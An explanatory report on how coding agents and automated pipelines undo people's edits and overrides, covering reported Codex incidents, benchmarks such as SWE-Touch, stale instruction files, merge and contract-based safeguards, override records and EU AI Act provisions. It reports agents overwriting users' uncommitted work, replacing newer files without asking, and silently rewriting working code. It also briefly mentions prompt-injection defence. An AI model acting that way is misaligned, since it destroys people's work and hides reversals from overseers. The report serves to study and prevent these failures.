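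An agent can avoid most of the risk of overwriting people's edits by replacing only the lines it needs to change. Rewriting whole documents can do damage even when nobody else is editing them. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields. Each model made 20 edits in sequence, in pairs where the second edit should have reversed the first. Three leading models of early 2026 corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Most models handled Python code without loss, but they did much worse in most other fields. The study counted all damage, so it doesn't show how often a model restored an earlier mistake.

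### Codex and changes it did not make

An agent can also notice a person's change and remove it on purpose. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that if anyone changed, added or moved files while Codex was working, it always restored them to the last committed version as "clean up". The thread contains no logs to confirm this one user's account. Another user suggested giving Codex its own branch, a separate line of versions that people can merge later.

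OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes a prompt that forbids Codex from doing what the user described: "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested". The prompt also tells Codex to stop immediately and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes, and to avoid destructive Git commands unless the user has requested or approved them.

When Sottiaux edited Codex's prompt file on 6 November 2025 (*feat*, 2025), the file already told the agent not to revert changes it hadn't made. It is unclear whether that rule came before or after the forum post. A 2026 release still included the rule, according to a copy of the prompt on a software tracking site (Tech Dev Notes, *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*).

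OpenAI may since have relaxed the rule about asking. *Old prompt (left), new prompt (right)*, an anonymous comparison of two Codex prompts, shows the ban on reverting in both versions. The older prompt tells Codex to stop and ask if someone else's changes directly conflict with its task. The newer one tells it to work with those changes and ask only if they make the task impossible. If the comparison is genuine, Codex now interrupts people less often but settles more conflicts on its own.

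A later forum post, *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, describes a more serious loss. The user had told Codex that the online copy of a project was months out of date and asked whether it could use that copy. According to the post, Codex then replaced the newer files on the user's computer with the outdated ones. It did not ask first, because the user had chosen a setting under which Codex requests approval only for actions detected as potentially unsafe. The user had no backup and recovered nothing from Git or the disk.

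This is also a single unconfirmed account, and Codex may have treated the question as permission. But the approval setting could have prevented the loss only if it had classified the replacement as unsafe. Copying files from a project's own repository is routine, and it was destructive here only because the local files were newer.

### When the person's edit is wrong

People often edit code during an agent's session. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, analysed a collection of real coding sessions and found that 59.0% contained changes attributed to the user. In August 2026 they published SWE-Touch, a test of how agents respond to such changes while repairing faults in software:

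1. Three models attempt each repair, which shows which parts of the code matter.
2. A separate agent writes a small edit to one of those parts. The edit looks plausible but is wrong, and averages seven lines.
3. The researchers keep the edit only if it doesn't solve the task and also prevents the known correct repair from working.
4. When the agent under test reaches that part of the code, a program applies the edit and sends a message from a simulated user who believes it is right. The program can do this up to three times.

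Nine models attempted 200 tasks with and without these edits. On average, the share they solved fell by 7.7 percentage points.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with wrong edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The interruption itself did little harm. When the researchers gave seven of the models helpful edits, their average fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points when the edits were wrong.

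These results measure how well agents reconcile a conflict, not how often they lose good corrections. Every edit in the main test was deliberately wrong, and an agent usually had to undo it to succeed. Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the task failed because the agent had kept the user's wrong code.

Agents acted against the user's last edit in 64 of 90 sampled runs across nine models. Claude Opus 4.8 typically reverted the edit with Git commands, including one that Codex's prompt forbids without approval. Models that removed or revised the edit more often tended to lose less.

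The simulated user also became more insistent with each message. By the third, it was instructed to demand that the agent stop reverting or rewriting the edit. An agent that obeyed would normally fail the task, but a real user whose correction was right might send the same message. An agent trained only on this test could therefore learn to overrule people who object. Tan and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of helpful, incomplete, ambiguous and conflicting edits, so that agents neither accept nor revert edits automatically.

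The test with helpful edits doesn't show how many good corrections survive either, because an agent could delete a helpful edit, write its own version and still be recorded as solving the task. To measure the loss of good corrections, researchers would have to insert correct edits, check whether they were still there at the end, and record whether the agent mentioned removing any.

### Old instructions that undo newer code

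An agent can reverse a team's decision even when nobody is editing at the same time. If a team changes how its code works but forgets to update the agent's instruction file (such as CLAUDE.md, or AGENTS.md for Codex), the agent receives an outdated rule at the start of every session.

Xu and Wu (2026) found in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that even in the project that produces Codex, an instruction file included an instruction for agents to update a document that someone had already deleted. The outdated instruction was there for 24 days.

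In their experiment, published in October 2026, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects. In each one, the instruction file specified one set of conventions and the working code followed another. For example, the file might require the "print" command for status messages while the code used a logging system. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. In half of the 320 runs, the user's personal instruction file included an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code where code and documentation disagreed, and to report every inconsistency it found.

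| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the existing code | 4.2% | 91.4% |
| Codex runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Replies that reported the conflict | 81 of 160 | 160 of 160 |
| Runs in which all tests passed | 89.4% | 100% |

In the 20 runs where Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of its 80 replies without the sentence, so most of these reversals were close to silent. Claude Code never rewrote existing code. It reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but the new code it wrote usually followed the outdated file anyway.

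Xu and Wu attribute this to agents receiving the instruction file as an instruction but the code as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a web page or document containing "ignore your previous instructions" can't take control of an agent. The same training gives an old line in the instruction file priority over the code it once described. The extra sentence works because it is also an instruction and specifically covers this conflict.

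The sentence is based on the assumption that the file is out of date, as it was in all 40 projects. That is often reasonable. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which people had never modified 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools after adding them. But sometimes the file is newer than the code. Suppose a team decides to stop using "print" and adds that rule to CLAUDE.md, but plans to convert the old code later. With the extra sentence, the agent would probably keep using "print" because the existing code does.

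This complicates the usual advice to put a lasting correction in a stored file instead of the chat. If the correction concerns a coding convention, the user may also have to change the code or state that the new rule takes priority. The sentence at least makes the agent report the disagreement, so the user has a chance to notice it.

### Wrong answers passed from one agent to another

Some systems divide a job between several agents, each passing its result to the next. Suppose one agent collects ticket prices and another writes the theatre's newsletter. Nadia corrects the price list that the second agent uses, but the first agent's message still gives the price as $40. The second agent now has two prices to choose from.

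Gong, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar conflict in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (September 2026). One model sent an answer to a second model, which also had its own evidence, such as text passages or the structure of a database. The researchers compared the second model's answers with and without the message.

In 2,667 cases, the second model usually answered correctly without the message. Seeing the message changed its answer to a wrong one in 297 of them (11.1%). In the worst of 25 combinations of model and test, the rate was 32%. In an audit of 82 of these changes, the second model had copied the wrong answer in the message 77 times (94%).

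Telling the second model to prioritize its evidence did not reduce the problem. Describing the message as unverified tool output made no clear difference on the test with enough data to judge. Letting the model answer first and then showing it the message also did not protect the correct answer.

Removing the message raised accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points when the first model was wrong, but lowered it by 21 to 25 points when the first model was right. A system that hides messages from the second agent therefore needs a fairly reliable way to identify the bad ones.

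The messages in the study displaced the models' own answers, not a person's corrections. A model might give more weight to a price if it knew that a person had checked it. The study's main model, GPT-4o mini, is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But if Nadia's correction reaches the second agent as just another number in a price list, it has the same status as the evidence in the experiment. The results suggest that the agent would sometimes print $40 anyway. Nadia would be safer correcting the first agent's source as well, and checking the price after the last agent has finished.

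### Checking for a conflict before saving

The simplest form of conflict detection is a written instruction, such as the one in Codex's prompt. It works only if the agent detects the conflict. At 10:06 the theatre's agent has no information about Nadia's edit, so a rule against reverting her changes doesn't help. A better instruction would be to reread each file just before changing it. *SWE-Touch and the Shared Workspace Problem* (2026), a blog post about Codex, recommends this, but the agent may still skip this step.

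Ordinary software can do the check more reliably. When the agent reads a file, a program calculates a checksum, a short code that changes if the contents change. Before the agent saves, the program calculates the checksum again and blocks the save if the two differ. In the theatre example, Nadia's edit at 10:04 would change the checksum, and the agent would have to read the file again.

According to the blog post, version 0.147.0 of Codex's command-line program did not track outside changes to files. The post includes a short script that compares checksums, but it is set to run after the agent uses a tool, which is too late to stop the agent from overwriting someone's edits. A dependable version would run before the tool does and stop anyone else from saving between the check and the write.

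*Orchestral AI* (Roman and Roman, 2026) describes an editing tool that requires an agent to read a file before changing it. This prevents the agent from overwriting a file it has never seen, but it wouldn't protect Nadia on its own, because the agent had read the file at 10:00.

A checksum covers the whole file, so it also blocks the agent if Nadia fixes a typo in an unrelated paragraph. Kubernetes avoids this by tracking each field separately, but ordinary text has no fields. A *three-way merge* provides a similar benefit by comparing both edited versions with their last common version.

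| Part of the file | Last shared version | Nadia's version | Agent's version | Merged version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket price | $40 | $34 | $40 | $34 |
| New show | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |

Only Nadia changed the price and only the agent added the show, so Git keeps both changes. If both had changed the price, Git would report a conflict and somebody would have to choose which price to keep.

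Working in separate folders or branches relies on the same method. The blog post argues that giving the agent its own folder eliminates the problem of a shared workspace. A separate folder prevents the agent from saving directly over Nadia's file, but someone still has to merge the two versions.

### A contract for each edit

RevGuard, the system that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026, adds limits on what the agent may change. Before the agent starts editing, the system turns the user's request into a contract that specifies:

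- the version of the files that the agent has read
- which files it may read and which it may change
- the maximum number of lines it may change
- exact pieces of text that must still be there afterwards

In one example, a user asks an agent to change the title of a research paper. The contract lets the agent change two lines of one file and protects the author's name and two section labels.

One language model drafts the contract, another reviews it, and an ordinary program produces the final version. The agent then prepares its edit, and the program checks a preview against the contract. The program saves only the exact version it previewed, and only if the underlying files haven't changed in the meantime. The agent can't loosen the contract once it starts preparing changes.

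For the theatre's website, the contract would record the 10:00 version. When the agent tried to save at 10:06, the program would find a newer version and reject the save. The agent would then have to reread the file, which would have the right price. If the new contract listed "$34" as protected text, the agent also couldn't change it back by accident.

Chen and colleagues compared RevGuard with simpler methods on 30 tasks. Each method ran 180 times, although one run of whole-file replacement produced no result. The researchers deliberately introduced faults, such as deleting a protected passage, and counted how many ended up in the saved files.

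| Method | Tasks completed | Faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch bound to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Three-way merge with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract drafted by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Replacing the whole file saved no faults, but it also completed almost none of the tasks, so it is hardly a practical alternative.

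Git merged the agent's changes cleanly in 176 of the 180 runs but still saved 123 faults, none of which was a lost concurrent edit. All the faults came from the 144 runs in which the agent's version broke a limit that Git doesn't check, such as the number of lines it could change. In the other 36 runs, the files changed in the meantime or somebody edited a different part of the same file, and Git completed every task without a fault. An ordinary merge would have been enough for a collision like Nadia's.

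In a separate test with 48 runs for each kind of contract, drafting and reviewing a contract cost only about one cent per run, or 13% of the total. But a contract that is too strict can block legitimate work. Agents in that test succeeded in 44 of 48 runs under contracts written by the researchers and 46 under contracts drafted by a model.

The study used only 30 tasks, drawn from three repositories. All were short edits to documents in LaTeX, a format for typesetting research papers. The agents used GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are small or older models. Many of the faults were of kinds the contracts were designed to catch, so the result of zero is little evidence about mistakes that nobody anticipated. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to the faults they tested and don't claim that the resulting documents were factually correct.

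### Why a clean merge can undo a correction

A merge compares lines of text and has no information about why anyone changed them, so Nadia's correction can fail in at least two ways without causing a merge conflict.

The agent could repeat the old price somewhere else. Suppose it read $40 at 10:00 and wrote a new sentence at the bottom of the page, "Tickets for all shows cost $40." Nadia changed only the price at the top. The two edits are on different lines, so Git merges both, and the page shows two prices. Her correction is still there, but a customer may read the old price.

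The agent could also change the price back after Nadia has committed her correction. The last shared version and Nadia's version now both have a price of $34. If the agent changes it to $40, perhaps because an old instruction file still gives that price, only one side has changed the line, so Git keeps $40. A three-way merge protects only changes made since the last shared version, so it no longer protects Nadia's correction once both sides have it.

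A checksum wouldn't help in the second case either, because the agent read the latest version before changing it. A contract could block the change only if it listed the price as protected text or barred the agent from editing that line. The model that drafts the contract receives "$34" among hundreds of other words and numbers, and it has little basis for protecting that number over any other unless something shows that a person corrected it.

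## What an override record needs in order to last

The theatre's software could protect Nadia's price if it could read who set the "$34" and on what terms. A program needs that information in separate fields that it can check before it writes a new value.

### One record, field by field

Suppose Nadia corrected the price because the theatre's director had cut standard tickets to $34 for the autumn season. Her record might look like this:

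| Field | Nadia's entry | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Author and authority | Nadia, as box office manager, who may set prices | Software can't distinguish her change from an agent's |
| Matter decided | A standard ticket costs $34, not $40 | Software protects the whole page or nothing |
| Scope | This price wherever the theatre publishes it, but no other ticket type | The newsletter keeps the old price |
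| Reason | The director cut the price on 4 September | Nobody can judge later whether the grounds still hold |
| Start | 5 September, 10:04 | An old file can look like a new decision |
| Expiry | 20 December, then ask the box office manager | The autumn price lasts into spring |
| Evidence that may reopen it | A later pricing decision by the director | Either anything can end the override or nothing can |
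| Who is told | The box office manager and the web editor | A reversal is silent |

The record protects the price only if every component that can change or publish it checks the record first.

| What happens | What the component does after reading the record |
|---|---|
| The website agent tries to save its old copy, with $40 | The program that saves files finds an active record for this price and rejects the change |
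| The ticketing company's nightly file lists $40, dated 1 September | The import program keeps $34, because the file is older than the record, and tells Nadia that the company still has the old price |
| The newsletter agent receives "$40" from another agent | It prints $34, because the scope includes the newsletter |
| An agent raises premium seats from $55 to $60 | The program saves the change, because it is outside the scope |
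| In November, the nightly file lists $36 and cites a new decision by the director | The import program asks Nadia, who confirms the price and replaces the record |

The expiry date needs an instruction for what happens next. If the software deleted the record on 20 December, the next outdated file could restore $40, which nobody had chosen for the new season. The instruction names a role as well as a date, so it still works if Nadia has left.

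An override's scope is easier to write down than to enforce. A program can check a price field, but a search of ordinary text for "$40" would also find a $40 gift voucher.

### Overrides that the planning model cannot edit

An agent that can edit the record can remove its protection. Tran and colleagues propose a method, Structured Authority Injection, that prevents this by separating the person's channel from the agent's. They tested it with language models that assign jobs to simulated robots.

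The supervisor fills in a form with fixed fields, such as the robot's number and the level of urgency. The form reaches the system through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that models normally use to call outside tools. A server checks the supervisor's credentials and rejects an incomplete form before the model sees it. The planning model can read the active overrides but can't create, change or delete them.

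| Type | Purpose | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Adds a limit missing from the model's data | Give robot 2 no more jobs, because its battery is nearly empty | The supervisor lifts it or the affected job is complete |
| Priority | Changes how urgent a job is | Treat job 6 as a cardiac arrest | The job, or every job of that type, is complete |
| Strategy | Sets how the robots should coordinate | Keep the robots in separate areas | A set number of planning rounds has passed or the mission ends |

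Constraints take precedence over priorities, and priorities over strategies. If the supervisor has barred robot 2 from jobs, it gets none until the supervisor lifts that constraint, even if it is the closest robot to a cardiac arrest. The model can break a "soft" constraint when no other assignment is possible. Within each type, a new override replaces an older one for the same robot or job.

Each planning round has four steps:

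1. The server adds any valid new override to the list and removes the one it replaces.
2. A program sorts the list by precedence and puts it at the start of the model's prompt, before the current state of the robots and the history.
3. The model produces a plan.
4. The program removes overrides whose jobs are complete and subtracts one from the countdown of each time-limited strategy. A strategy for the next five rounds therefore applies to exactly five plans.

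The program reinserts the list every round, so an override stays in the prompt as the history grows. Constraint pinning protects an agent's rules from compaction in the same way.

The paper is inconsistent about when constraints end. In one passage they last until the supervisor lifts them, but the published algorithm also removes them when the affected job is complete. If robot 2's constraint ended when the robot finished its current job, the model could send it out again on a nearly empty battery.

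Step 3 has a more basic gap because the algorithm does not check the plan against the overrides, so a model that can't delete a constraint can still produce a plan that breaks it. For a hard limit, a separate program should reject any such plan.

### Mixed results, and no test of persistence

Tran and colleagues ran nine models through eight scenarios, five times with the relevant override and five times without. The averages below come from their published success rates.

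| Scenario | Type of override | Models that did better | Models that did worse | Average success without and with the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent medical job far away | Priority | 1 | 0 | 92%, 94% |
| Robots must spread over two zones | Strategy | 1 | 1 | 89%, 94% |
| Priority and zone rules together | Both | 1 | 0 | 91%, 100% |
| New job appears partway through | Priority | 6 | 2 | 83%, 78% |
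| One job is in a sealed room | Constraint | 4 | 0 | 42%, 72% |
| Jobs need particular types of robot | Constraint | 1 | 3 | 92%, 92% |
| Narrow corridor | Strategy | 2 | 4 | 79%, 66% |
| Two jobs need at least three robots each | Strategy | 2 | 3 | 78%, 78% |

Of the 71 usable comparisons, 18 improved, 13 got worse and 40 stayed the same. The clearest gain came from the sealed room, where the override was an instruction not to assign an impossible job. Four models completed none of the jobs without this override and 50% or 75% of them with it.

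Other models did much worse with an override. When a new job appeared partway through, ASI1's success fell from 80% to zero. In the corridor, DeepSeek-R1 used up its output limit before assigning any job, so the table omits that run. The largest reduction in prompt length, 38% for GPT-4o, also came in the corridor, but GPT-4o's success there fell from 100% to 57%, which outweighs the benefit of a shorter prompt.

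These results show how models respond to extra information, but not whether structured overrides last longer than ordinary ones, because the models in the comparison group received no override. An ordinary chat message might have helped just as much.

The paper's abstract reports that authority decays less over successive planning rounds, but the experiments don't measure this. The section on "authority persistence" reports how much time the robots spent working, moving, stuck or idle. A direct test would give one group of models an instruction as a chat message and another group the same instruction as a structured override, then compare how often each group follows it after one, ten and fifty rounds.

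The design also assumes a single trusted supervisor. If two supervisors issue conflicting constraints for the same robot, the later constraint applies, regardless of which supervisor has more authority.

### A record of what the person changed

In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for work that people and agents share. In their June draft, a reviewer who changes an agent's work creates an override that records the exact edit, the reason, the reviewer's identity, the time and the final version. Nadia's edit would be an instruction to replace the value in the price field with 34, which a program can apply or check far more easily than a comment in a chat.

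Two optional fields could help an override last. One is an identifier that stays the same through every revision, in addition to the separate identifier for each version. If an agent rewrites the theatre's page next month and keeps the shared identifier, a program can find Nadia's correction to the earlier version.

The other field records whether the person kept the original intent. A reviewer who softens the tone of a letter sets the field to "true", because the decision in the letter stands. In one of the paper's examples, a law firm partner raises the limit on a client's liability claims from 12 months of fees to 24 and sets the field to "false". That could warn a later agent not to restore the 12-month limit in a better-worded clause.

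CHAP stores these facts but doesn't make later agents act on them. Its core reads only the identifier of each version, and the mark for intent is purely informational. If an agent gives its new draft a fresh identifier, the link to the correction is lost. Shahid and colleagues also deliberately left out periods of validity, so the theatre would have to add its own expiry rule and a check before saving.

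Nobody has shown that the software makes overrides last. The project has built versions in two programming languages that implement all 39 of the protocol's methods and pass the same set of technical tests, but no independent team has built one yet. The paper lists trials in real workplaces as future work, and its detailed workplace stories are illustrations.

A lasting record also keeps personal information. In one story, an insurance claimant mentions a bereavement, which becomes part of the grounds for the handler's decision. Entries are never removed from CHAP's log, which is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure in EU data protection law. The paper recommends storing sensitive material elsewhere and putting only a reference in the log, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with the right to erasure.

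### How long an override should last

Overrides are worth preserving because the person who made them has often seen evidence the software lacks. Someone whose correction is lost may not find out until the harm is done, and staff who see their corrections vanish may stop making them.

But people also make bad overrides. Shahid and colleagues warn that reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. If the record of a discriminatory override were permanent, the system would keep applying that override under a manager's name.

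Suppose staff make 1,000 overrides on the same day, and 100 are wrong from the start. Another 90 become outdated at a steady rate over the year, 60 of them because of changes that appear in records the software monitors. Complaints expose 20 of the wrong overrides, and false alarms reopen 40 good ones. We optimistically assume that reviewers always reach the right answer. The table shows the results at the end of the year.

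| Rule | Good overrides lost | Bad overrides still in force | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0 | 190 | 0 |
| Ends after six months, and the old result returns | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| Reopened by evidence | 0 | 110 | 120 |
| Reopened by evidence, plus one review of everything after six months | 0 | 15 | About 1,070 |

These figures are invented, but they show which errors each rule allows. In this example, automatic expiry, which some payment and email filters use, is better than a permanent rule only if keeping a bad override does more than about four times as much harm as losing a good one. Reopening overrides on evidence removes 80 bad ones and requires 120 reviews. Adding the six-month review removes another 95, but requires ten extra reviews for each one removed. That may be worthwhile for a bank's sanctions clearances, but hardly for ticket prices.

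Evidence can justify reopening an override only if the record identifies what the decision was based on. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records this for software projects. It ties each piece of evidence to a version of the code and marks it as stale when that version changes. Exceptions have a scope and an expiry date.

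In one hypothetical example, a company is phasing out passwords that open a whole workspace in favor of narrower permissions, but lets two named programs keep using the old passwords for a limited time. An agent working from an outdated copy of the code adds a third program that uses them. The tests pass because the test system approves every request. The record of the exception shows that it covers only the original two programs, so the change is held for a person to decide.

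There is also little evidence for this system. Ten developers judged two cases in each of three text formats. Of the 20 responses for each format, 18 were fully correct for one format and all 20 were for the other two. The cases were too easy to show which format works best, and the study did not test whether old decisions survived.

An operator can also apply more scrutiny to broader or longer-lasting overrides. One employee might correct a single payment, while a permanent exception for a class of customers would need a second person's approval. The EDPS describes a version of this "four-eyes principle" in which the two people decide without seeing each other's answer. That makes it harder for one careless or dishonest employee to create a lasting exception, though it won't help if both follow the same bad policy.

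### Measures an operator can compute

The most direct measure is the share of overrides that software undoes without a human decision:

reversion rate = overrides undone with no human decision / overrides re-evaluated

The reversion rate is the share of re-evaluated overrides that the software has undone. Suppose a company made 2,000 overrides last month, and its software has re-evaluated only 400 of them and undone 60. The reversion rate is 15%. Dividing by all 2,000 would give a reassuring 3%, mostly because the software hasn't yet re-evaluated the other 1,600.

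Measuring the time to reversal needs similar care, because people properly end some overrides before software can undo them. The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, a standard method from medical statistics, takes the overrides still in force in each period, calculates the share that survives the period, and multiplies these shares together.

| Week | In force at the start | Undone by software | Ended by people at the end of the week | Survived the week | Survived so far |
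|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 40 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 150 | 6 | 44 | 96% | 91% |
| 3 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 87% |

Software would undo an estimated 13% or so of overrides within three weeks if people left them alone. Dividing the 21 reversals by the original 200 overrides gives only 10.5%. The 13% estimate assumes that the overrides people ended were as likely as the rest to be undone by software.

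Both measures require a log that separates human decisions from automated ones. An operator without one can start by counting *repeat overrides*, where staff correct the same matter more than once. This count misses reversals that nobody noticed and includes cases that changed for good reasons, but it still identifies cases worth checking, such as a customer whom staff have cleared three times.

*Replayed test overrides* find failures before a real person suffers one. The operator creates a fictional case, overrides the automated result, and then triggers whatever might undo the override, such as a rescan, an old data file, a retrained model or a compaction. The test should check whether the override held and, if not, whether the right people received a notice. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports, Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray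 scans to keep screeners alert.

Even if 100 test overrides all survive, the true failure rate could be about 3%. The tests also need harder cases, such as a copy with a new account number or a correction whose author has left, because software recognizes exact repeats most easily.

The operator should track how often reviewers uphold an override after new evidence reopens it. If they uphold 95 of every 100, the triggers for reopening are probably too sensitive. If they uphold almost none, overrides may be staying in force too long.

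### Whether EU law requires an override to last

The EU's AI Act has rules on both overrides and feedback loops, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of the Act as amended in July 2026, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation, and to stop the system safely. The article doesn't set how long an override lasts or require notice if the system reverses it.

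A lawyer could argue that it implies some persistence, because people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" for as long as it is in use, and an override that disappears overnight is hardly effective. But the phrase "in any particular situation" suggests a power over one output at a time, so a company could reply that its staff are free to override the next one too.

Within Article 14, the rule on certain biometric systems comes closest to protecting an earlier decision. The organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two people reject a match and the system finds it again the next day, the organisation still can't act without two confirmations. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

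The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning after they go on the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This requirement could cover a high-risk model that learns from its own past rejections. It does not require the next version to keep a person's correction, and it may not cover a model that stays fixed between releases.

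Another part of Article 15 applies more widely. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. An old data file that overwrites a correction fits that description well, but the duty is much less specific than the US rule that a credit reporting agency must notify a consumer when it reinserts a deleted item.

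Neither article applies yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. Under *Article 113 entry into force and application*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities' frameworks as reasons for the changes.

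The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight does not fill the gap. It expressly offers no legal interpretation, and it focuses on whether a person can step in before an output takes effect. It calls for standard measures of how well oversight works but does not propose one for whether a correction lasts.
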